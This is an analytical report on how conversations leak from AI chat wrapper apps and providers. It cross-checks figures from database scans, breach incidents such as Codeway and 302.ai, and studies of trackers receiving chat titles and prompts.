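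*Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the closest figure to a count of failures. A classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, flagged roughly 4,000 apps as exposing privacy-sensitive data, each with at least 85% confidence. Ganglani reports this as 15.9% of all Lovable apps that use Supabase, but 15.9% of those 34,545 apps would be about 5,490. The percentage almost certainly refers to the 24,664 sites that sent records without a login, since 15.9% of those is about 3,920.

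| Group | Sites | Share of all Lovable projects found | Share of those on Supabase | Share of those sending records without login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Lovable projects found | 159,041 | 100% | | |
| Using Supabase | 34,545 | 21.7% | 100% | |
| Sending records without login | 24,664 | 15.5% | 71.4% | 100% |
| With email addresses in the records | 7,403 | 4.7% | 21.4% | 30.0% |
| Judged privacy-sensitive | about 3,920 | 2.5% | 11.4% | 15.9% |

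The same 3,920 sites can therefore appear as 2.5%, 11.4% or 15.9%. The right figure for how often a Supabase-backed Lovable app exposes sensitive data is 11.4%. The 2.5% figure is too low for most purposes because it is calculated as if every project on another backend were safe, though the researchers did not test them. Those untested projects include the ones that use Lovable's own database feature.

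Ganglani also highlights more than 200,000 "private user messages". These seem to have come from one ordinary forum where people wrote to each other, because Cornelißen's list of examples groups more than 200,000 chat messages with over 80,000 of a forum's user profiles. Readers could easily mistake them for chatbot conversations, since the report is about apps made with AI. The messages may be just as private as a chat with an AI model, but they are not evidence that AI chats leaked. If they came from one site, their number also doesn't show how many sites leaked messages.

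Crissy Field says its sample does not represent all Lovable apps. Common Crawl collects pages its software can find on the public web, so it could easily miss an internal tool or a new app that no other site links to. Crissy Field also sells security reviews, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. This is a good reason to check which count the headline uses, though not a reason to disbelieve the counts.

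### Why other Supabase scans disagree

Other researchers have scanned Supabase sites, and their results vary widely too. UpGuard, a security company, checked about 300,000 websites in a study from September 2026. According to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, UpGuard found sites through two large web directories and used each site's public key to request a table called "users". Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, gives the same count of 16,326 readable databases, more than half of which contained personal data.

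Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a database of known software flaws, quotes a social media post about an earlier scan of Lovable apps. Cornelißen also mentions a study from May 2026 in which Christopher Helm looked at German websites. The results line up like this:

| Scan | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard, as Abbi Labs reports it | About 300,000 websites that use Supabase | Tables that anyone could read | 16,326 (5.4%) |
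| The same scan | The same websites | Readable tables with personal data | 9,104 (3.0%) |
| 2025 scan, as Intruder quotes it | 1,645 Lovable apps | Databases that anyone could read | 170 (10.3%) |
| Crissy Field, from Ganglani and Cornelißen | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | Records judged sensitive | About 3,920 (11.4%) |
| Helm, as Cornelißen reports it | Supabase databases behind 670 German websites | Open databases | Nearly half |

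All of these concern the same backend host, so differences between Firebase and Supabase cannot explain the spread. UpGuard's low rate fits its narrow test, which would miss a site that kept its private data under any other name. Its sample also included many sites not built with Lovable, some of which may have been built by professional developers. The two Lovable scans agree fairly well at 10% and 11%, but they were more than a year apart and counted different things, so part of the agreement may be luck. Helm's figure is the hardest to interpret because it depends on how many of the 670 sites used Supabase and on what Helm counted as open, which could include tables meant to be public, such as opening hours.

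A low rate can also come from starting with a very broad group. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable and similar tools, of which about 5,000 (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. But the firm started with assets that were already public, many of them no doubt on purpose, and looked for company secrets instead of customers' data, so a leaking wrapper might not be among the 5,000.

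### What the counts support for wrappers

The evidence suggests that roughly 1% to 50% of wrappers leave stored chats or user records open to strangers at any one time. The low end comes from the two broad Android scans, at 0.7% and 1.4%. Both probably understate the rate for wrappers, because they used narrow tests and included many apps with nothing private to expose. The high end comes from Harry's 51.5%. It could in principle be higher, since he tested only for Firebase faults. But the only published figure for open data that is well above his, Firehound's 99%, is not a rate.

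Within that range, the best guess seems to be about one in ten to one in five. The rates for the Lovable scans and the health chatbots were 10%, 11% and 19%. This is reasoning by analogy. Most Lovable apps are not wrappers, the health study covered only 16 apps, and neither group is evidence about the popular wrappers with millions of users. Codeway, one of the bigger wrapper companies, left its database open, though a well-funded company may employ people who check its access rules.

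The width of the range matters in practice. If someone has used five wrappers, each with the same independent chance of being open, the chance that at least one was open is about 5% when the individual chance is 1%, 56% when it is 15%, and 97% when it is 50%. The average matters much less to an auditor looking at one particular app, who will learn more about it from a test with two dummy accounts than from any of these surveys.

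Two gaps in the scans make it more likely that the true figure is higher than they suggest. Most scans query a database or file store directly. None of the large ones reports testing whether a wrapper's own server hands one user's chats to another, so wrappers with only that fault would count as safe. The scans also cover a limited period. Suppose 12% of wrappers are each open for one month of the year, at different times. A scan on a single day would find about 1% of wrappers open, but someone with three years of chats in an app needs to know the share that were open at any point, which is 12%.

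A study could narrow the range by starting with a list of wrappers instead of databases. Ibrahim and colleagues have shown how to build one. They searched Google Play for terms such as "chatbot", followed the store's suggestions of similar apps until no new ones appeared, and checked by hand that the apps used a language model. Researchers could do the same in Apple's store, remove the first-party apps, and pick 400 wrappers at random. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if the true rate were near 50%, and about 3 points if it were near 10%. Sampling popular and obscure apps separately would let them estimate the share of users affected as well as the share of apps.

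The researchers would run the two-account test on each app's database, file store and company server, using the same route as the app and requesting only their own test chats. They would list apps they could not test separately instead of counting them as safe. They would also record which apps keep chats on a server, so they could report the exposure rate with and without the apps that have nothing to expose. Repeating the test every month for a year would give the share of wrappers that were open at any point. The main obstacle is permission, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to agree. A regulator with the power to inspect apps is therefore better placed than a university to run this study.

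## Reading the record of known incidents

Until a regulator runs such a study, individual incidents are the most detailed evidence of how private chats get out. They can't show how often apps leak chats, and reports of them need careful reading. Almost everything published about the Codeway exposure, for example, goes back to one researcher's account, and some of the numbers changed as news sites repeated it.

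These questions are worth putting to any incident report:

1. What did the app store? A chat is more dangerous beside an email address than on its own.
2. How much of it could outsiders reach? A company may keep years of chats and expose only one week's log.
3. For how long? The exposure starts when the fault appears, which may be long before anyone finds it.
4. Who found it, and do they sell anything that a frightening number would help to sell?
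5. Did anyone else read the data? "No evidence of access" means little unless someone checked complete access records.
6. Did the company tell its users?
7. Did a regulator act? Publishing a company's own notice is a much smaller step than investigating or fining it.

### The Codeway exposure

404 Media's description of the database covers chat histories and settings, but not contact details. Those appear in Mondaq's *Two Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters in Türkiye 2026 January* (2026), a law firm's digest of breach notices in Turkey. According to its entry for Codeway, the breach involved the email addresses and usernames of Chat & Ask AI's registered users, and the content they had shared in the app. The digest doesn't establish that the addresses were stored in the same table as the chats, but an account ID would normally link the two. The addresses matter more than any of the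 totals, because a stranger who had them along with the chats could find out who had asked the app about suicide.

Accounts of the fault differ. 404 Media described a database that anyone could access by making themselves an "authenticated" user. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* describes a different fault, access rules set to public. Malwarebytes had given public rules as a common example of a Firebase mistake, and Hackread may have mistaken that example for the actual finding.

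Harry, the researcher, told Codeway about the fault on 20 January 2026, and 404 Media published its story on 29 January. *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that, according to Harry, Codeway fixed the problem across all its apps within hours. That doesn't show how long the chats had been exposed, and Hackread notes that the database may have been vulnerable for a long time before Harry reported it. Nobody could date the exposure from the oldest chats, because they could have been there for years before somebody loosened the rule. Codeway is better placed to find out, since Firebase's console keeps earlier versions of a project's rules. Without a start date, someone who stopped using the app in 2024 cannot tell whether strangers could ever read their chats.

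The million messages Harry copied came from 60,000 users and were about one in every 300 messages. Nobody has shown that anyone else got in, but no published access records rule it out.

Codeway did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, and no published account mentions the company contacting its users. Its website had promised "enterprise-grade security", citing an SSL certificate, compliance with EU data protection law and ISO standards. An SSL certificate helps protect a message on its way to the server, but not once it is in the database.

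The digest entry shows that Turkey's data protection authority knew of the exposure. The entry is not a penalty or a finding of fault, and no account of the case reports either.

The figures for the size of the exposure look contradictory. The second pair below comes from the OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated.

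| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million messages, over 25 million users | Harry, through 404 Media | Messages in the database and the users they came from |
| Over 406 million records, over 18 million users | CovertLabs, through the OECD | Records of any kind and the users they belonged to |
| Over 50 million users | Codeway's own claim | Unclear |
| Over 50 million downloads | Hackread | Installations from both app stores |
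| Over 10 million downloads | Google Play, through Maiberg | Android installations only |

The first two rows almost certainly describe the same database at about the same time. The OECD dates its entry 20 January, the day Harry contacted Codeway, and CovertLabs' count is probably Harry's own work. A record can be a message, a profile or a group of settings, so the 406 million records could easily include 300 million messages.

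The user counts are harder to reconcile, because the larger record count is paired with the smaller user count. Harry's sample contained a million messages from 60,000 users, or about 17 each. At that rate, 300 million messages would have come from 18 million users, which is the OECD's figure. The other seven million might be accounts that never sent a message, or users of Codeway's other apps. The match could be luck, because all these numbers are rounded and Harry may not have chosen his sample at random.

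The last three rows measure the app's popularity. 404 Media wrote that the app "claims" more than 50 million users, Malwarebytes gave the same figure without "claims", and Hackread reported it as downloads. The figure seems most likely to mean downloads. Google Play shows downloads in bands, and "10 million+" covers anything from 10 million up to the next band at 50 million, so a total of 50 million across both stores is quite possible. None of the three figures counts the people whose chats were exposed. A journalist summarizing the incident in one sentence could write that a researcher reported access to about 300 million messages from 18 to 25 million users, and copied a million of the messages.

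### 302.ai

In October 2026 Cybernews reported that the aggregator 302.ai had left one of its file stores, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) relays Cybernews's count of 17.6 million files, totaling 22.72 terabytes and including more than 144,000 chat logs.

The totals are a poor guide to how many conversations leaked. Images, video and audio made up about 22.3 of the 22.7 terabytes, and less than 1% of the files were chat logs. More than 26,000 ZIP archives also held conversation summaries, prompts, replies and attached files. A smaller store could have been worse for privacy if it had contained only chats. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a higher total than 17.6 million, perhaps because someone rounded up and added "over".

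Each chat log held the user's prompts, the replies, the model, the times and the cost. Some also held dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which Cybernews thought the users had probably typed in themselves. So even an aggregator that kept its customer accounts in a separate, secure database could have exposed people's identities through the chat text.

Some of those people may never have heard of 302.ai. Cybernews found logs from a customer-support chatbot belonging to a well-known maker of sex dolls. Customers who wrote to the chatbot were, as far as they knew, dealing with the manufacturer, but it passed their conversations to 302.ai, which sent them on to a model provider and kept a copy. 302.ai may not know how to reach those customers, so a warning would have to go through the manufacturer, which Cybernews did not name.

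The files went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably an accident but could not be certain, and it did not report when the exposure began. It found no evidence that criminals had taken the files. But it had not seen the storage account's own records, where a download by somebody else would normally appear if those records were switched on. Its finding is therefore much weaker than the same finding from an investigator who had read them.

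### Four more cases

Two companion apps from the Hong Kong developer Imagime Interactive, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, leaked messages as they moved between parts of the system. The developer used software called Kafka to transfer this data in real time, and had left the Kafka server without a password. Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images* reports that Cybernews found more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 users. The leak affected far fewer people than Codeway's but revealed much more about each of them, with about 107 messages per user compared with 12 to 17.

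These figures are roughly consistent with the download counts. About two-thirds of the affected users, or about 267,000 people, had iPhones or iPads, and Chattee, by far the more popular of the two apps, had about 300,000 downloads from Apple's store. The leak contained IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match against other stolen data, but no names or email addresses. It also contained purchase records, and some users had spent as much as $18,000.

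A report can easily understate how long a server was exposed. Cybernews found the server on 28 or 29 August 2025 (Teiss gives both dates), told the developer on 5 September, and reported it to a computer emergency response team on 15 September. The server was closed by 19 September. heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* dates the vulnerability from the end of August to mid-September, which treats the day of discovery as the first day of the exposure. But search engines that list internet-connected machines had already indexed the server by the time of the investigation, so it was probably open earlier, and three weeks is the minimum length of the exposure.

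Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) describes how Vyro AI, which makes image generators and chatbots, exposed logs by leaving an Elasticsearch server unprotected. Elasticsearch stores large amounts of data for quick searching. Reports put the company's downloads at 150 million across all its apps. But its chatbot Chatly had only a little over 100,000 on Google Play, and the server held just a few days of logs at a time, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*.

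Even a few days of logs could expose much older chats, because these logs included login tokens as well as prompts. Anyone who copied a token while it was valid might have used it to enter the account and read its whole history. New entries also kept arriving, so a stranger who returned every few days could have collected a long archive. Search engines had indexed the server since mid-February 2025. Cybernews found it on 22 April but did not disclose it until 22 July. If the server stayed open in the meantime, users remained at risk.

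Bondu makes a talking toy for children. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes a web portal that let anyone with a Gmail account read more than 50,000 chat logs, along with personal details. The portal followed the same "any signed-in user" rule, except that a stranger didn't have to create an account with the toy company.

An apparent breach of OmniGPT, another aggregator, became public in February 2025 when someone posted chats and contact details on a hacking forum and said they came from the service. Hackread later listed the case as a breach that exposed sensitive user information.

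It is less clear whose models the toy and the companion apps used than whose models the aggregators used, but who made the model doesn't affect how a chat log leaks.

| Case | What outsiders could reach | Cause | Known time open | Who revealed it | Proof that criminals got in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeway, January 2026 | About 300 million messages; email addresses and usernames | Firebase access rules | Start unknown; closed within hours of the report | Independent researcher | None |
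| 302.ai, October 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Public file store, probably by accident | Unknown | Cybernews | None |
| Chattee and GiMe, autumn 2025 | 43 million messages; 600,000 images and videos | Kafka server without a password | At least three weeks | Cybernews | None |
| Vyro AI, 2025 | A few days of logs at a time; login tokens | Elasticsearch server without protection | At least nine weeks | Cybernews | None |
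| Bondu, January 2026 | Over 50,000 children's chat logs | Portal open to any Gmail account | Unknown | Security researchers | None |
| OmniGPT, February 2025 | Chats and contact details | Unknown | Unknown | Someone on a hacking forum | Yes, if the posted data were genuine |

These reports point to a data protection authority for only one of the six, Codeway, and the known step in that case is a breach notice. None of the reports describes a company writing to its users.

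### Whether criminals got in

At most one of these six cases, OmniGPT, shows access by criminals, and the evidence for that originally came from the apparent thief. In the other five, the only outsiders known to have had access are the people who reported the fault.

Many companies lack the access records that would prove a theft from an open chat database, so the known incidents don't show that criminals rarely bother with these databases. Google Cloud and Azure both leave detailed records of reads from this kind of storage switched off until the customer turns them on, because the records cost money to keep. A small wrapper company may therefore be unable to find out whether anyone copied its chats, and it could truthfully say "We have no evidence of misuse" even if someone had.

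A 2026 experiment gives some idea of how much theft goes unnoticed. Dragos, an industrial security company, planted secrets in nearly two million AI prompts and waited for someone to use them. The secrets included unique web links and working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. No legitimate system had any reason to use a key, so an attempt to log in with one meant that somebody had read the prompt. Each key was different, so Dragos could trace it to the exact request and the service that had received it. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches at companies that host AI models.

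The earliest theft dated from mid-July. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three hosts knew about the attackers until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during several short periods in late October and tried some of the keys within hours. The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

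These were hosting companies, not wrappers, and the attackers broke in instead of finding data left exposed, so the experiment doesn't show how often exposed chat databases are stolen from. But without the planted keys, all three breaches might still be missing from the public record. The method also undercounts thefts, because it detects a thief who tries a key or opens a link but misses one who only reads the conversations.

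The entries are still incomplete. The aggregator OpenRouter removed three hosts from its service on 22 November and notified the customers it thought might be affected. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* points out that neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named the hosts or confirmed that Dragos's three are the same as OpenRouter's. OpenRouter's customers include app developers, so those apps' users will learn of the theft only if the developers pass on the warning.

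### What never reaches the record

Outsiders found all five of the exposures with no known thief by searching for them, and Cybernews found three of the five. The record therefore favors exposures that Cybernews and a few independent researchers can find quickly, such as servers open to anyone who connects. Like the large scans, it tends to miss wrappers whose own servers let one user see another's chats, because finding that flaw requires a tester to work out how each app makes its requests.

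Companies seldom report their own incidents, and those that do can look worse than those that don't. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, disclosed an incident that exposed some chats from Notion's AI assistant. It was Fireworks AI's second disclosed incident. A customer who only counted incidents would choose a competitor with none, even if that competitor had never checked its systems.

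Some exposures stay out of the record because the company denies them. Imagime, like Codeway, did not respond to questions, which left the researchers' account unchallenged. A flat denial is harder to deal with than silence, especially for a researcher who responsibly kept no copies. To test the claim, a reporter can open an account and type an unusual phrase into a chat. If the researcher can read the phrase back, the fault is real, and they have only had to open the chat of someone who consented.

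The people who do publish often gain from large numbers. Malwarebytes ended its article on Codeway with an advertisement for its own VPN, a service that encrypts a customer's internet connection. A VPN would not have protected the messages in Codeway's exposed database. News sites also prefer figures that make better headlines, so they cited Vyro's 150 million downloads when reporting on a server that held a few days of logs. Some reports give downloads or terabytes instead of the useful number, which is how many people's chats were exposed. Companies benefit from smaller numbers, and Codeway could have corrected Harry's figures but did not answer when 404 Media asked.

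Entries also disappear from the record over time. Harry's registry drops apps once they are fixed, and Turkey's regulator now removes breach notices after 60 days. CMS's *KVKK limits publication period for data breach notices to 60 days* reports that notices stayed online indefinitely until a decision of 25 December 2025 set the limit. If the regulator posted Codeway's notice in January, it was due to be removed by the start of April. An auditor who checks the company today could find nothing in either place, and would have to know about the incident already to search for it in old news stories. Anyone who relies on a notice or a registry entry should save a dated copy the day they find it.

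## Finding leaks outside the database, and comparing providers' own apps

A wrapper can leak conversations even if its database is secure, because its chat page usually runs trackers, which are pieces of code from other companies. Sites add them to count visitors, find faults or measure whether an advert worked. Google Analytics and Meta's Pixel are common examples. A tracker sends data straight from the user's browser to the company that made it, so the database's access rules don't apply.

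### The Stony Brook study

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), from Stony Brook University in New York, is the most detailed test of this. It examined the websites of 42 AI chat services between 6 and 20 May 2026. Of these, 25 are general-purpose services chosen using a public popularity ranking, including ChatGPT and Claude as well as wrappers such as ChatOn. The other 17 specialise in health, law or education, where questions tend to be more sensitive.

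On each general-purpose site, the researchers opened a fresh browser, created an account and accepted any cookies. They asked about the weather in a city, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and then switched between the two chats while their software recorded every request the browser sent. On the specialist sites, they paired a routine question with a sensitive one, such as a question about immigration status or symptoms of anxiety. They then searched the recordings for the exact question, the title the site had given the chat, and the account's email address. They counted a leak only if one of these reached a tracking, analytics or advertising service, and ignored companies that only host files or process payments.

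A recording like this shows that a title left the browser but not what triggered the leak. The researchers therefore retested nine of the leaking sites in a modified version of Chromium, the browser Chrome is built on, which logs what a page's code does. They tried five actions in separate runs: sending a prompt, returning to an old chat, deleting a chat, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button. If a title turned up only in the run where they returned to an old chat, that action was the trigger. The log also showed which piece of code had read the title and from where on the page.

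| | General-purpose sites | Health, legal and education sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tested | 25 | 17 |
| Sent chat titles to trackers | 13 | 8 |
| Sent prompts word for word | 4 | 5 |
| Leaked a title or prompt and also sent the email address | 11 | 8 |
| Average requests per prompt | 540 | 353 |
| Average requests to trackers | 118 (22%) | 140 (39.7%) |

The specialist sites sent only about a fifth more requests to trackers. Their percentage in the last row is almost twice as high mainly because they sent far fewer requests of other kinds. Most of the tracker requests contained nothing from the conversation. Even on the education sites, the leakiest group, about three-quarters carried no title, prompt or email address.

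The leak counts in the specialist column need a small correction because the researchers seem to count iAsk twice there but only once among the 17 sites. iAsk appears in the study both as an education site and, in its "companion" mode, as a health chatbot. If it is counted once, seven separate services sent titles and four sent prompts.

That companion mode was also the only one of seven health chatbots that leaked a title or prompt, so the study is poor evidence that therapy chatbots in general send confessions to advertisers. Five of the seven education sites and two of the four legal sites leaked a title or prompt. The paper's text mentions legal sites sending prompts about immigration status, but its site-by-site table lists only titles for them, which can reveal someone's immigration status just as well.

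Google received more than 40% of the general-purpose sites' tracker requests, and Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received more than 70%. Someone who spreads sensitive questions over several chat sites may therefore still be leaving traces with the same four companies.

### How a page title gives away a private question

Suppose the woman who asked about her antidepressant uses a wrapper's website. The site titles her chat, perhaps "Antidepressant and new medicine", so that she can find it again, and shows the title in the browser tab. Trackers routinely read that text. In an online shop, it might be "Men's Running Shoes". On a chat site, the same code picks up a summary of her question, even if nobody at the wrapper company decided to share it.

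The researchers tested nine sites action by action. All nine sent a chat's title to trackers when the researchers reopened the chat, because trackers treat that as a visit to a new page. Six also leaked a title or prompt as soon as the researchers sent a message. Writesonic sent a chat's title to Google Analytics even when the chat was being deleted.

Whole prompts leaked in other ways. You.com put the question in the page's web address, which trackers also collect, and sent Google an average of 92 requests containing the question for every prompt. ZenoChat and Writesonic used Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records what appears on a page so that the site's staff can watch how people used it. Clarity collected the question from the text box before the chat had a title.

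A tracker normally recognises a browser by a cookie, which lets the company behind it group the woman's chats together without knowing who she is. If the same company also receives her email address, it can link those chats to her by name. On eight of the 13 leaking general-purpose sites, one company received both chat data and email addresses. Two sites sent them in the same request, and four sent them separately with a shared identifier. On the other two, the researchers saw no shared identifier, though the company could probably match the requests by internet address. AI Lawyer, one of the legal sites, sent the title and the email address together to Meta and ByteDance.

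Many of the specialist sites scrambled the address with a hash before sending it. A hash always turns the same address into the same string, so a company that already has the woman's address can hash its own copy and compare. Hashing therefore offers little protection against Google or Meta, where she may well have an account. The titles and prompts were sent as plain text.

The experiment shows that these companies received the titles, but not whether anyone there looked at them or used them to choose adverts.

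### What a single test can miss

The study covers websites only, and a wrapper's phone app may contain different trackers. The researchers connected from the eastern United States, used free accounts and ran one session per setting. They saw more leaks from most sites with Gmail accounts than with other addresses, but say confirming this would take a separate study. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question during the study, and TheLawGPT fixed its leak after the researchers reported it.

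Two other teams tested some of the same sites that spring. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chat sites. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) from IMDEA Networks in Madrid examined the web and mobile versions of nine prominent services. The last column below follows the summary of their results in Wannenmacher's *KI-Chatbots* (2026).

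| Site | What Jazlan and colleagues saw leave (April) | What Bekos and colleagues saw leave (May) | What Oliveira and colleagues saw leave (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Chat identifier | Title | Chat link and identifiers |
| DeepSeek | Chat identifier | Title | Nothing from the conversation |
| Mistral | Nothing from the conversation | No title or prompt | Chat link and title |
| Grok | Chat identifier | Title | Links and titles; text and screenshots of shared chats |
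| ChatOn | Prompt and part of the reply | Title | Not tested |

Some of these differences come from definitions, since the Stony Brook team did not count a chat's link as a leak. Others are real disagreements, such as the Stony Brook team finding that DeepSeek sent titles to ByteDance when the Madrid team did not. The country, the cookie choices or the week of the test could each explain this. Finding a leak is much stronger evidence than finding none, because a recording that contains the user's own question can hardly be a mistake, while a clean recording may only mean that the tracker did not fire that day.

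ChatOn's result in April was the worst in the table. Like Genspark and SeaArt, it sent Clarity readable text from both sides of the conversation, and the name and email address shown on the page. All three companies' privacy policies name some of the outside firms that receive data, but none mentions Clarity.

An auditor can repeat the simple part of these tests in under an hour, using the developer tools built into any desktop browser:

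1. Start recording network traffic and sign up with a new email address.
2. Ask a question that contains an unusual word, start a second chat, and then go back to the first.
3. Search the recorded requests for the word, the chat's title and the email address, and note which companies' servers received them.

The third step misses text that a tracker has encoded or hashed. Jazlan and colleagues allowed for this by searching for many transformed versions of each item.

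Browser tests can't detect what a company's own server passes on afterwards. LeakyLM, the Madrid team's disclosure page from May 2026, describes a settings file for Claude's website. Under those settings, if users accepted optional cookies, Anthropic's servers would send data about them to eleven advertising and analytics services. The data included the user's email address and the chat's link, but the settings blocked the chat's title. An ad blocker in the browser can't stop these transfers, and outsiders will learn about them only if the company exposes evidence like that file.

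### Extensions, resellers, log files and staff

A browser extension with permission to read web pages can read a chat as it appears on the user's screen, so encrypting the connection doesn't hide the chat from it. Bekos and colleagues cite a report by the security company Koi on extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms. In its headline, Koi says that "privacy" extensions sold eight million users' AI conversations for profit. Eight million is presumably the number of people who had the extensions installed, some of whom may never have used a chatbot.

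Browser extensions that offer AI help can also leak private information. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a UC Davis audit presented in August 2025, tested nine of these assistants, including Monica, Sider and Merlin. According to UC Davis, they often collected personal and sensitive information and sent it to trackers as well as their own servers. A wrapper's developer can do very little about an extension on a customer's computer. Switching to a provider's website doesn't protect the customer either, because the extension can read that page too.

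Resellers of API access are even better placed to see private conversations, since they handle every prompt and reply as plain text. Nobody seems to have measured how many of them read, keep or sell what they pass on. The exposed chat logs at 302.ai show that at least one aggregator kept copies.

A study of website chatbots gives some idea of how common such middlemen are. Many small businesses add a chatbot to their site with a ready-made plugin. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined ten commercial plugins that send every message through the plugin company's servers on its way to the model provider. Visitors may not know that the plugin company exists. The plugin companies offer site owners a dashboard with features that include logging. The study found these plugins on 12,208 websites in an April 2025 web archive. In an earlier spot check, 86 of 116 sites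 with such a plugin had a working chatbot, so perhaps 9,000 of the 12,208 did.

Dragos's method of planting a unique secret in each prompt would also work on resellers, but it would again miss anyone who only read or stored the text.

Log files can expose conversations that an app is otherwise designed to keep private, because developers tend to think of logs as separate from users' data. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested LM Studio and Ollama, two programs that run AI models entirely on a person's own computer. They put a random code into each prompt and later searched the programs' files for it. Under the default settings they tested, LM Studio had written the prompts to a plain-text log, and the researchers could still read them days later. They found no such copies from Ollama. Turning off the `logSensitiveData` setting and restarting LM Studio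 stopped the logging.

These programs send no messages to another company, so they are not wrappers in the sense used here. The result is still useful because people choose local models for privacy, but a default setting kept a readable copy that any other program on the same account could open. A wrapper's servers can also keep readable copies, on a much larger scale, as Vyro AI's exposed logs showed. The owner can test for this in the same way, by sending a message with a unique phrase and then searching every log for it, including the logs of outside services that collect error reports.

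The same researchers found a fault in llama.cpp, free software for running AI models on a computer or server. If the operator turns on conversation saving, a customer with a valid key can load another customer's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts, and in 126 of them the model then repeated a secret the other customer had typed. A company that serves several customers from one such server could expose their chats even without a conventional database.

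The evidence on staff access is the weakest. Incogni's review of AI companies' privacy policies, reported in heise's *Prompts, phone, location, social media*, found that almost all of the companies share prompts with "service providers". Such a policy allows outsiders to see chats but doesn't show how often anyone looks. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a wrapper's employee reading customers' conversations. That is not very reassuring, because an employee who browses the database through the ordinary admin screen leaves nothing for an outside researcher to find.

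The April finding about Clarity is the closest thing to a measurement, since anyone at ChatOn, Genspark or SeaArt with a login to the replay tool could presumably watch users' conversations. An auditor should ask for a list of everyone with access to the database, the logs and any replay tool, and ask whether the company records each time one of them opens a chat.

### Whether going straight to the provider is safer

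Using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly avoids a wrapper's mistakes, but the providers have exposed chats too, most often through the "share" button. Sharing a chat creates a public web page that search engines can list. In *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data*, Cox (2026) reported in July that anyone could find many Claude users' chats and creations through Google. Some contained home addresses or the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats had appeared in search results in the summer of 2025. Many of these users presumably meant to show the chat to one person and did not realise that strangers could find it.

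According to LeakyLM, anyone with the link to a Grok chat could read it by default, even if the user had not pressed a share button. Chats by people who had not signed in were always public in this way. Grok also sent the links to trackers, so a company that received one could have opened the whole conversation. The Madrid team had no evidence that any did.

ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, argues that the disclosure is more dramatic than its evidence, because a leaked link could open a chat only on Grok and in some Perplexity settings. That seems right about links. ChatGPT and Claude links opened only for the chat's owner unless the owner had shared it. It doesn't dispose of the titles, though. LeakyLM also reports that ChatGPT sent the chat's title to Google Analytics for signed-in users of the free version, whether or not they had refused cookies, and a title needs no link to be revealing.

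The September paper extended the work to nine services. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on something from the conversation itself. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after cookies were refused. That figure includes every service still running, whether or not it still received chat titles.

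Providers have also mixed up or exposed stored chats. Gabriel (2026), in *Meta-KI Muse macht, was sie will*, reported in November that Meta's AI agent Muse had allegedly confused people's chats, and that a Meta employee had called it an extreme violation of privacy. A better established case dates from March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with chat history among more than a million log entries, so a large provider can make the same basic mistake as a small wrapper.

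Using a provider's app doesn't always keep outside developers away, either. ChatGPT offers custom versions called GPTs, which other people build and can connect to outside services. In *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the 500 most popular GPTs and found 91 that sent requests to such services. (Their introduction gives 109, which appears to be the number of outside web domains.) The researchers could open a privacy policy for only 92 of the 109 domains. One of the broken links was a placeholder the developer had never replaced.

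Most of these failures occur in the provider's consumer app. A message that reaches OpenAI through a wrapper doesn't pass through ChatGPT's website, so ChatGPT's trackers and share pages can't leak it. But the message can still leak through any trackers, share links or mix-ups in the wrapper itself.

The wrapper also keeps its own archive, in addition to whatever the provider stores. The company with the full archive is usually the smaller one, which may have nobody assigned to check access rules and is less likely to attract researchers who would report a fault. A provider's archive is more valuable to an attacker, but a provider can also afford a full-time security team.

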